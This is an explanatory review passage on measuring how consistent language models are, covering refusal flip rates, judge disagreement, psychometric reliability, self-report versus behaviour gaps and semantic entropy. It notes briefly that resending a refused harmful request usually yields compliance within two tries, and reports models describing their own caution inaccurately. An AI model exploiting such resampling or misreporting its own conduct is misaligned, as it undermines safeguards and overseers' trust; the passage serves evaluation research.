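Even at temperature 0, 5 to 12 percent of requests flipped. Rounding differences and judge errors both contribute, as Qwen 2.5's responses showed. The judge was more consistent on Llama 3.1 8B, which gave identical text all five times for 643 requests. The judge assigned mixed labels to only one of those requests, so most of Llama's flips at temperature 0 probably come from the model, unless the judge was much less consistent on the responses that did vary.

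The instability is concentrated in requests about copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that the 112 copyright requests had a mean index of 0.568, and 89 percent of them were unstable. The mean was 0.862 for requests about hacking, with 22 percent unstable, and 0.990 for the 15 about self-harm, with none unstable. Copyright requests also had the highest rate of full compliance, 45.9 percent. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing such material counts as harm. The same models would have looked considerably more consistent on a collection with fewer copyright requests.

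Larsen also reports that, within each model, requests that got more compliance were less stable, and interprets this as wavering on borderline requests. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself. These models refuse most requests every time, so a request that ever gets full compliance has usually had mixed responses, which lower its stability.

### How labels and judges change the rate

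A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the responses of two of the models and agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1 percent of about 35,000 responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters much as Fleiss' kappa does for a group, was 0.62. Kappa is lower because both judges labeled most responses as refusals, so chance alone would have produced about 71 percent agreement.

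The disagreements were mostly in one direction. The Llama judge labeled as refusals 940 responses that Claude labeled as full compliance, and the reverse happened only six times. Refusal and full compliance are opposite stances, whereas Huang's two judges never assigned opposite stances to answers about dilemmas. The choice of judge also changed the headline flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B, which was 32 percent of requests with the Llama judge and 27.3 percent with Claude.

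When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. The difference isn't an estimate of judge error, because dropping disputed responses also removes borderline answers that the models really gave and keeps any mistakes that the judges share.

The number of labels affects the flip rate even more. With three labels, the average flip rate for the four models was 24.9 percent. For the same responses, it fell to 17.8 percent when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4 percent when he counted it as refusal.

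### How many samples are enough?

Larsen tested how often the majority label from a few samples of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from the full set. At temperature 0, a single sample matched in 98.7 percent of cases. At temperature 1, one sample matched in 90.3 percent and three in 94.8 percent. When samples were pooled over all temperatures, one sample matched in 92.5 percent, three in 95.1 percent and ten in 97.8 percent. Larsen therefore recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

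This advice is probably a little optimistic, because each small set was drawn from the same samples that determined the right answer. At a fixed temperature, that answer was the majority of only five responses. Agreement with the model's long-run majority would be somewhat lower.

The advice also applies only to researchers who want the majority label. If a model complies with a request 5 percent of the time, its majority label is "refuse", and 86 percent of three-sample tests will contain only refusals. A tester would need 59 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one compliance. Someone who wants the harmful answer can send the request again. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, and estimated that in the median case two attempts would be enough to get one.

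All four models are small by current standards, so the flip rates may not apply to larger models, but sample size, judge and labels would affect the flip rate of any model. Each request was also tested with only one wording, and rewording can change refusals too.

### Reliability of a test score

A flip rate counts changes on single items. Psychologists usually combine many items into one score and ask whether it is reliable, meaning whether measuring again would give the same result. Researchers who give personality and value questionnaires to language models have adopted these methods. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) reviews this work and asks for evidence of test-retest reliability, parallel-forms reliability and internal consistency before anyone interprets a score.

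Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same test is given twice. Its usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If xᵢ is the first result for case i and yᵢ the second, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Test-retest correlation can be calculated over the items in one model's test, or over several models that took the same test. A high correlation over items means the model agrees most strongly with the same statements each time. A high correlation over models means the models keep their relative positions. A uniform shift doesn't change either correlation, so a model that answered every item one point higher the second time would still get a correlation of 1.

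In one respect, language models are better suited to retesting than people, because a model starts a new conversation with no memory of the first test, while a person may remember their answers and repeat them. But the company that runs a model may update it between the two tests.

Parallel-forms reliability compares two versions of a test that are meant to be equivalent. Researchers can use the same correlation, with x from one version and y from the other. For tests with a few fixed answer options, they can also count the answers that stay the same, which measures pairwise agreement between two paraphrases.

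Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used this count on 17 models and three established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. They reworded every item and also gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. Most models kept the same answer after the rewording about as often as people did, though the two smallest Gemma 3 models fell below the human range on the racism scale. Most models also kept at least three quarters of their answers when "Your answer:" was changed to "Your answer?".

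Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 percent of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 percent on the sexism scale, which is close to what random choice among five or six options would produce. The order of the options doesn't change their meaning, so these two models' scores are weak evidence about sexism or racism. Rewording the items alone would not have revealed this problem.

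### Intraclass correlation

With more than two repetitions, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in answers that comes from differences between the things measured:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

If the cases are items, the numerator is the variance between the items' true average answers, and σ²_within is the variance of repeated answers to the same item. (With requests as the things measured and copies of a model as the repetitions, the same ratio describes how dependent the copies are on each other.)

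There are several ways to estimate it. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, used the version that statisticians label ICC(3,1):

ICC(3,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) MS_E).

k is the number of times the model took the test. MS_R measures how much the items' average answers differ, and MS_E measures the variation left after removing the average of each item and of each run. Like the Pearson correlation, this version doesn't count a uniform shift between runs as an error.

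The coefficient has the same weakness as kappa. It falls when the items all get similar answers, even if the model is no less stable. Two invented models each answer four items twice on a scale from 1 to 5, and each changes one answer by one point:

| | First run | Second run | Test-retest r | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with varied answers | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Model with uniform answers | 5, 4, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 0 |

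For the first model, the single change is small compared with the differences between items. For the second model, the change is the only variation in the answers, so the intraclass correlation is 0. The Pearson correlation is undefined because the second run has no variance. If the second model had answered 5 every time, the intraclass correlation would also be undefined.

This matters for value questions because models tend to give the socially desirable answer to all of them. A model that rejects every statement in favor of cruelty, every time, is as stable as possible, but its coefficient would be low or undefined on a scale made up only of such statements. A wider mix of statements would raise the coefficient, as it would with kappa.

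Shao and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, on subjects ranging from fairness and loyalty to sadistic impulses. Each model took the whole set five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate request. Item-level intraclass correlations and test-retest correlations were high for most models in both languages. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less consistent. Nearly all models endorse fairness and reject sadism, so some of this reliability reflects how different the items are from one another.

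A second result doesn't depend on the spread of the items in this way. The team trained classifiers on four of the five runs, then used them to identify which model had produced each set of answers in the fifth. They were right about 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. A classifier trained on English answers was still right 78 percent of the time when identifying models from their Chinese answers. Repeated runs of one model are therefore much more alike than runs of different models, as test-retest reliability over models requires.

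However, the procedure removed some of the inconsistency before anyone measured it. If a model refused an item or replied "not applicable", the program sent the item again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first usable answer. A model that refused an item half the time would end up with no answer in only about 3 percent of runs. Even so, 13 percent of answers were missing from the final data, and 38 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's were. The intraclass correlation used only items with a valid answer in all five runs, so it left out many items that a model sometimes answered and sometimes declined.

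### Internal consistency

The items in a questionnaire scale are supposed to measure the same thing, so respondents who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The standard measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1951. For a scale with m items,

α = m/(m − 1) · (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s²_total).

Here sᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents, and s²_total is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who agree with one item also agree with the others, the totals spread out much further and alpha approaches 1. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With equal item variances and an average correlation of 0.5, 10 items give an alpha of 0.91 and 30 give 0.97.

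A high alpha doesn't show what the items have in common. Lin warns that training models to be agreeable can inflate alpha. If models differ mainly in how strongly they lean toward the flattering answer, their scores on all the flattering items will rise and fall together across models, and alpha will be high whatever the scale was meant to measure. The same tendency makes each model's answers more alike, which lowers an intraclass correlation over items even as it raises alpha.

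Alpha also needs a group of respondents, and it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent with a language model. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and decline to report alpha because they see no settled way to draw a proper sample of such individuals. Another option is to create many respondents from one model by assigning it different characters.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, with a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. It has three items for each of the theory's 19 values, which are arranged in a circle. Neighboring values, such as independence and a taste for novelty, tend to go together in people, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and conformity,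 conflict.

The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. With this prompt, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers every time or to answer differently on items about the same value. Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0 gave some values the same score in all 300 runs, so the team could not calculate correlations for those values. The other prompts assigned the model a name, a demographic profile, a short biography that it had written, or a value. The value prompt, which the team calls a Value Anchor, told the model to answer as a person who, for example, obeys all rules and laws.

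To compare the models with people, the team drew a map for each prompt on which values lay close together if their scores correlated. They then aligned each map with one for more than 53,000 human participants and summed the squared distances between the two, so 0 would mean a perfect match. The basic prompt gave results from 0.42 to 0.92, and the Value Anchor prompt gave results from 0.10 to 0.23. When told to value one thing, the models generally rated neighboring values on the circle high and opposite values low.

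Rozen and colleagues conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities, but that a suitable prompt can produce a population of coherent characters. The characters' coherence shows that a model can work out which values usually accompany the one in its instructions, but is no evidence that the model has those priorities when nobody assigns them. The models also answered all 57 items in one conversation, so they could have matched later answers to earlier ones. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be more coherent under the basic prompt. Shao and colleagues found that newer models gave recognizable and repeatable profiles without an assigned character, though this is a different test from whether a model's values follow the structure of the value circle.

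### Why reliability limits validity

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores mean what the researcher takes them to mean. One way to check is to correlate the scores with something they ought to predict, such as behavior. Reliability sets an upper limit on that correlation. Suppose that a score X is the sum of a stable part and random error, and that its reliability R_X is the stable part's share of the variance. A measure of behavior Y has a reliability R_Y in the same sense. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add variance to both measures but nothing to what the measures share. The observed correlation is then

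r_XY = r_stable · √(R_X · R_Y),

where r_stable is the correlation between the two stable parts. Since r_stable can't exceed 1, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40, or 0.63, with behavior, even if the measure of behavior is perfect. If that measure also has a reliability of 0.40, the limit is 0.40.

A weak correlation can therefore mean that the questionnaire is unrelated to behavior, or only that one of the measures is noisy. A study has to report the reliability of both measures to distinguish the two. Low reliability rules out a strong correlation, but even a perfectly reliable measure can be unrelated to what it is supposed to measure, like a bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms no matter who stands on it.

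### Do stable scores predict conduct?

Jung and colleagues compared their three questionnaires with tasks that people give to models. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the team counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users who were moving to the same city, and the team compared how prosperous the neighborhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

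The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But none of the scores predicted behavior on the tasks well. The correlations were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but emphasized women's warmth and generosity in its letters for them.

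Random measurement error alone can't explain a reversal, since it pulls a correlation toward zero and not past it. With only 16 models in the comparison, though, the reversal could be due to chance. The researchers suggest the reversal may occur because a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a letter does not. Each subject also had only one behavioral task, so a different task might have given a different ranking.

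Another possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people contain the wrong questions for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis, which groups items by how their answers vary together, produced five scales with 100 items in total.

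The scales are excellent by the usual standards. Scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or more, and every alpha was at least 0.930. Contreras analyzed the two halves of the data separately and found the same grouping of items in each.

To measure conduct, Contreras sampled 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The table compares each model's description of itself with the human ratings:

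| Scale | What a high score means | Alpha | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | 0.974 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.936 | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | 0.930 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
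| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Given the reliability of the human ratings, correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low average. The human raters and the model judges also agreed moderately well with each other, at 0.51 on average.

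Guardedness is the clearest case, and the closest of the five to a value. The human ratings were most reliable here, so people could see real differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' self-descriptions did not match them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

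Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71 percent of the maximum possible given the reliabilities, although the confidence interval includes zero. However, the correlation between self-described verbosity and word count was only 0.12, so models that described themselves as verbose did not reliably write longer responses.

The choice of judge also matters in this comparison. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. With model judges alone, the scale would have appeared to work. Contreras treats this result as suggestive because it comes from a single test that narrowly reached significance.

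The wider finding warrants caution because models from the same developer are not independent cases, and a study would need about 50 models to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.40. Twenty prompts may also have given the models too few opportunities to show caution or boldness. The gap may also reflect a difference between answer formats rather than between what models say and what they do. When Contreras compared agree-or-disagree items with multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

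That last result is a failure of parallel forms within the questionnaire, which the high test-retest correlations did not reveal. It suggests that a stable score predicts how a model will answer the same kind of question again, but may not predict its answers even when the format only changes from statements to scenarios. A claim about how often a model refuses or complies needs a direct test of refusals, like Larsen's.

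Direct tests have a reliability problem of their own, however. Contreras's human ratings of deference had a reliability of only 0.31, with a median of 37 ratings per model across the five traits. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a measure after q times as much data of the same kind:

R_q = qR / (1 + (q − 1)R).

To raise 0.31 to 0.80, q would have to be about 9, which means more than 300 ratings per model. Averaging also helps explain why the questionnaire scores are so repeatable. If a single run had a reliability of only 0.40, the average of 30 runs would have a reliability of 0.95, though any one answer would remain just as unpredictable.

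## Semantic entropy: counting meanings instead of wordings

Two free-text answers can take the same stance without sharing a sentence. Asked whether a clerk should carry out an order of doubtful legality, a model may write "She should do it, since following instructions is her job" in one conversation and "Yes. Judges can sort out the legality later" in another. A program that compares the wording finds no match, although both answers mean yes. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers with the same meaning and then computing the entropy of the groups.

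Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Both teams wanted to detect made-up answers to factual questions. Several of the difficulties in applying the measure to values arise because they did not design it for that purpose.

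### The algorithm

The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw several answers to one prompt, usually ten, each in a fresh conversation.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. Answer A entails answer B if B must be true whenever A is. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other.
3. Put equivalent answers in one group and add up their probabilities, or simply count them.
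4. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

If p(s) is the probability of answer s, then a group c has the probability p(c) = Σ p(s), summed over the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program attaches the question to each answer, because "Paris" is a complete claim only as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" To save time, it compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

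In an example from the 2023 paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 1.36 bits. (The paper gives 0.94 because it uses natural logarithms.) Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

Companies don't always reveal the probability of a whole answer, so Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version that uses only the number of answers in each group. It detected errors about as well as the original. For value questions, the counts are also easier to interpret, because a group's share of the answers estimates the fraction of instances that would give that kind of answer.

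### What the measure was built to detect

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model given the same prompt several times about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighboring one. High semantic entropy suggests that the model is guessing in this way. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one in 79 percent of random pairs, compared with 69 percent for a measure of entropy that ignored meaning.

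Semantic entropy doesn't detect errors that a model repeats every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer in only 58 percent of pairs of right and wrong answers, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, because models tend to state misconceptions confidently.

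Value questions have no agreed right answer to check semantic entropy against, and high entropy isn't necessarily a sign of error. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, point out that a question such as "What is a date?" has several valid answers with different meanings, so a model that varies among them isn't making a mistake. The same is true of a model that represents a range of views on a contested moral question.

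### Grouping by stance or by reason

A factual answer usually makes one claim, but a moral answer often gives a verdict and a reason for it. Suppose that a model answers the question about the clerk ten times, in ten different wordings:

| Stance | Reason | Number of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Following orders is the job | 3 | "She should do it, since following instructions is her job." |
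| Yes | Courts decide what is legal | 2 | "Yes. Judges can sort out the legality later." |
| Yes | Refusing would hurt the public | 2 | "I'd go ahead, because people depend on that office." |
| No | The law outranks a superior | 2 | "No superior can authorize what the law forbids." |
| No | The clerk could be punished | 1 | "Too risky. She may end up in court herself." |

The entropy over the texts is log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, which is the maximum for ten samples and shows only that no two answers had identical wording. Grouping the answers by stance gives one group of seven and one of three, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Grouping them by both stance and reason gives five groups, with an entropy of 2.25 bits.

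The 2.25 bits consist of the 0.88 bits of variation in stance plus 1.37 bits of variation in the reasons for each stance. Reporting only the total would make the model look close to random, even though seven of its ten answers recommend the same action. Those seven answers rest on three different principles, which the 0.88 figure alone would hide.

The right way to group answers depends on the purpose. Grouping them by stance is enough to estimate how many of a thousand instances would carry out the order. But the reasons may help predict what the instances would do if circumstances changed. For example, an instance that complies because it thinks courts decide what is legal should stop once a court rules against the order, while one that complies because it sees following orders as its job might not.

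The standard algorithm does not let the researcher make this choice. "Yes, because following orders is her job" does not entail "Yes, because judges decide what is legal", so requiring strict entailment in both directions would separate them and give an entropy near the 2.25 bits. The entropy could be even higher, because a bare "Yes" follows from either answer but entails neither, so it would start a sixth group. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with factual questions. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the algorithm treated the model as uncertain.

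For their tests on longer texts, they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if either entails the other and they don't contradict each other. On value questions, that rule can make the result depend on the order of the answers. If the bare "Yes" comes first, every reasoned yes entails it and joins its group. If the answer about following orders comes first, the answer about judges starts its own group, because neither entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that even under the strict rule, the classifier's mistakes can make groups depend on the order of comparison, though they rarely saw this cause problems with factual answers.

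A researcher who wants to group answers by stance can skip the entailment step by having a judge label each answer's stance and then computing the entropy of the labels. Multiple-choice questions don't need the step either, because grouping by entailment reduces to grouping by the chosen letter, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes. Entailment is more useful when nobody has listed the possible answers in advance, which is more often true of reasons than of stances.

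### Models W and S

If the answers of models W and S were free text and the grouping by stance were perfect, the semantic entropy for each paraphrase would be:

| | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.18 bits |
| Model S | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.85 bits |

Semantic entropy makes W look stable and S look erratic, as the within-prompt modal share did. W's five "no" answers to the fourth paraphrase form one group, so the entropy is 0, just as it would be for five "yes" answers. The formula uses the size of each group but not the stance it represents, so semantic entropy at a single prompt cannot detect a wording effect, however large. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing the question as a possible extension of their method, but their experiments varied only the random seed.

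Entropy adds information to the modal share only when the answers fall into more than two groups. If seven of ten answers agree, the modal share is 0.7 however the other three are grouped, but the entropy is 0.88 bits if those three agree with each other and 1.36 bits if they all differ.

### Answers that don't fit into groups

Language models often answer moral questions by listing considerations on both sides without taking a position. Such an answer entails neither yes nor no, so it needs its own group. If a model gave the same balanced overview ten times, its semantic entropy would be 0, the same as if it had said yes ten times. The score alone cannot show whether the model took a position, so it has to be reported with a description of the groups.

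Long answers are harder to compare, because two of them may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They had a language model break each biography into single claims and write six questions for each claim. They then collected three new answers to each question and computed the entropy for each claim separately. The method worked well for facts about a person's life. Applied to a moral essay, it would measure whether the model keeps making the same points, but the overall verdict may depend on how the model weighs them.

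Some researchers avoid the difficulty by using the prompt to restrict how the model can answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes moral scenarios in which models had to take a clear side in at most 50 words. Such answers are easy to group, but a model that would normally have given both sides may choose one almost arbitrarily, so the instruction itself can create inconsistency.

Scoring refusals is another problem. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". That makes sense for a factual question, where declining to answer suggests ignorance. But refusing to help with something harmful is a stance, and a model that refuses ten times in a row is perfectly consistent. The biography test's rule would give those refusals maximum entropy, while counting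 them as the same stance would give them zero.

Even without such a rule, refusals are easy to group wrongly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94 percent accuracy. In most of the errors, it put wordy refusals that belonged together into separate groups. A model that refuses at length, with a different apology each time, would then look less consistent than one that refuses briefly.

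Shared boilerplate can cause the opposite error. If every answer opens by calling the question deeply personal and closes by advising the reader to consult a lawyer, a yes and a no may share nine sentences and differ in one. The overlap could lead a classifier to group them as having the same meaning, and the score would not reflect their disagreement.

Even correct merging can hide a conflict. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' free-text moral answers into formal logic and counts the contradictions among them. In one scenario, an employee has repeatedly broken company policy but shows real remorse. One response required exploring alternatives before deciding in every case, which was logically inconsistent with the other responses. Grouping by stance would miss such a contradiction whenever the final recommendations matched. Grouping by reason would separate the answers but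 would not show that the reasons were incompatible, because entropy treats all groups as equally different.

### Errors in the entailment test

Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labeled cases from each of two question sets. It was right 92.7 percent of the time on one and about 95 percent on the other. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical, it was right in only 61 of 100 cases.

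Sorting ten answers into a group of seven and a group of three takes between 11 and 15 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers. At 92.7 percent accuracy per comparison, the program's chance of making no mistakes would be between 32 and 43 percent if errors were independent. One mistake can change the entropy considerably. Wrongly splitting a single answer from the group of seven raises it from 0.88 to 1.30 bits, while wrongly moving one answer from the group of three to the group of seven lowers it to 0.72 bits.

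Newer checks suggest that the problem persists. *Anchor and Check* (2026) applied an entailment classifier to short answers to trivia questions, and an audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8 percent clearly should not have been merged. It is usually obvious whether two trivia answers match. Hedged moral answers are harder to compare, so the error rate could well be higher for them, though none of these audits measured it.

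A further difficulty is that a judge may confuse some pairs of meanings more often than others. A judge of moral answers, for example, would probably confuse a cautious yes with a balanced overview more often than with a firm no. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyzes such a judge mathematically and finds that how fast the best possible estimate improves with more samples depends on how the errors are distributed among the pairs, even if the researcher knows every error rate exactly. A single accuracy figure for the judge is therefore not enough to correct the entropy.

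### Bias with few samples

Even with perfect grouping, a small sample usually underestimates the entropy, because rare groups may not appear in it. If a model answers yes with probability 0.7, the true entropy is 0.88 bits, but the average estimate is 0.71 bits with five samples and 0.80 with ten.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on four sets of factual questions with five models of up to 12 billion parameters. It compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples and found that the usual estimate was too low on average. Estimates based on answer probabilities had the same bias as those based on counts.

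Their remedy borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If f₁ of the n answers are the only member of their group, the estimated coverage of the sample is

C = 1 − f₁/n.

The Chao-Shen estimator, named after two statisticians, uses this coverage to correct the entropy:

H = −Σ C pᵢ log(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ].

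Multiplying each observed share pᵢ by C reserves some probability for groups that did not appear. The denominator is the chance that a group of that size appears at least once in n samples, so dividing by it gives rare groups more weight.

In the clerk example, both stances appear more than once, so C is 1 and the correction raises the entropy only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90 bits. Grouping by reason leaves one of the ten answers alone in its group, so C is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 2.25 to 2.59 bits. Grouping by reason therefore needs more samples than grouping by stance.

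McCabe and colleagues improved this estimator by also using the entailment probabilities to estimate the number of groups. Their version came closest to the reference value for every model and question set. On biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error for Gemma 3 12B from 1.79 to 0.69. However, no correction removes the bias entirely, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

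McCabe and colleagues also warn that wrongly splitting groups pushes the estimate upward. So a study with few samples and an overly strict classifier has two biases in opposite directions, and readers can't tell from the published number which is larger.

Some semantic entropy scores of 0 are accurate but uninformative. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that training a model on people's preferences makes its answers to a question much more alike. After one such training stage, a model kept 66 percent of its uncertainty about each next token, but the diversity of its complete answers collapsed. When all the samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0, so it can't rank such questions by uncertainty. This is a defect for error detection. The 0 is still partly a real finding about consistency, because the sampled answers do agree, but it doesn't show how close the model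 came to answering differently.

### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it treats two answers as either the same or completely different. It can therefore treat "yes, because following orders is her job" and "yes, because judges decide what is legal" as being as different as a yes and a no. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaced the groups with degrees of similarity.

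Their method puts the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix K, scaled so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

KLE = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K, which summarize how many separate directions the answers spread in. The formula is Shannon entropy with these eigenvalues in place of probabilities.

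For example, suppose the two yes answers above and one no each have a diagonal entry of 1/3. If no two answers are similar, the eigenvalues are all 1/3 and the entropy is 1.58 bits, as with three separate groups. If the two yes answers count as identical, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.92 bits, as with grouping by stance. If they count as half similar, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the entropy is 1.46 bits. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping, so semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

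The similarities come from the entailment classifier, which compares each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the total is the weight of the link between the two answers in a network. A formula called the heat kernel then spreads similarity along the links, so two answers count as more similar if both resemble a third. In 60 tests with 12 models and five sets of factual and mathematical questions, this version generally identified wrong answers better than semantic entropy. With Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia questions, it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 77 percent for semantic entropy.

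For value questions, graded similarity would place a balanced overview partway between yes and no instead of in an unrelated group, because such an overview is typically neutral toward both. But "neutral" also covers unrelated answers, so an irrelevant reply would count as half similar too. The result also depends on a setting for how far similarity spreads. If it spreads very far, the entropy of any connected set of answers approaches 0. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same weights and setting, and neither choice has a natural justification for moral disagreement. Reporting entropy separately by stance and by reason conveys much of the same information and is easier to interpret.

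### Use on moral and political questions

Few published studies appear to apply entailment-based semantic entropy to moral or political questions. The closest studies mostly compute entropy over a fixed list of actions or positions, which amounts to grouping answers by stance.

For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,367 scenarios, about half clear-cut and half ambiguous, each with two possible actions. They mapped each answer to an action and computed the entropy of the actions, both for a fixed form of the question and across several forms. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* applied the same measure to four models with six repetitions per scenario. All four were generally consistent, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most consistent and OpenAI's o3 the least. With only six samples per scenario, some of the low entropy values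 may reflect the bias described above.

In politics, *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) sorted answers on polarized topics into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral, and computed the entropy of the three categories. It then combined the entropy with the direction of the answers into a single bias score, which shrinks when the answers are scattered. A low score can therefore come from a model that is reliably neutral or from one that sometimes leans strongly one way and sometimes the other. The entropy by itself distinguishes these two cases, so it is more informative than the combined score.

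*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) comes closer to grouping by reason. It identifies which of 60 values appear in the explanations that people and models give for their moral judgments, and computes the entropy of those values for each dilemma. People's explanations drew on a wider range of values than the models' did, whether or not people agreed about the dilemma. This entropy measures the variety of reasons rather than the consistency of repeated answers, but the same list of values could be used to group repeated samples from one model.

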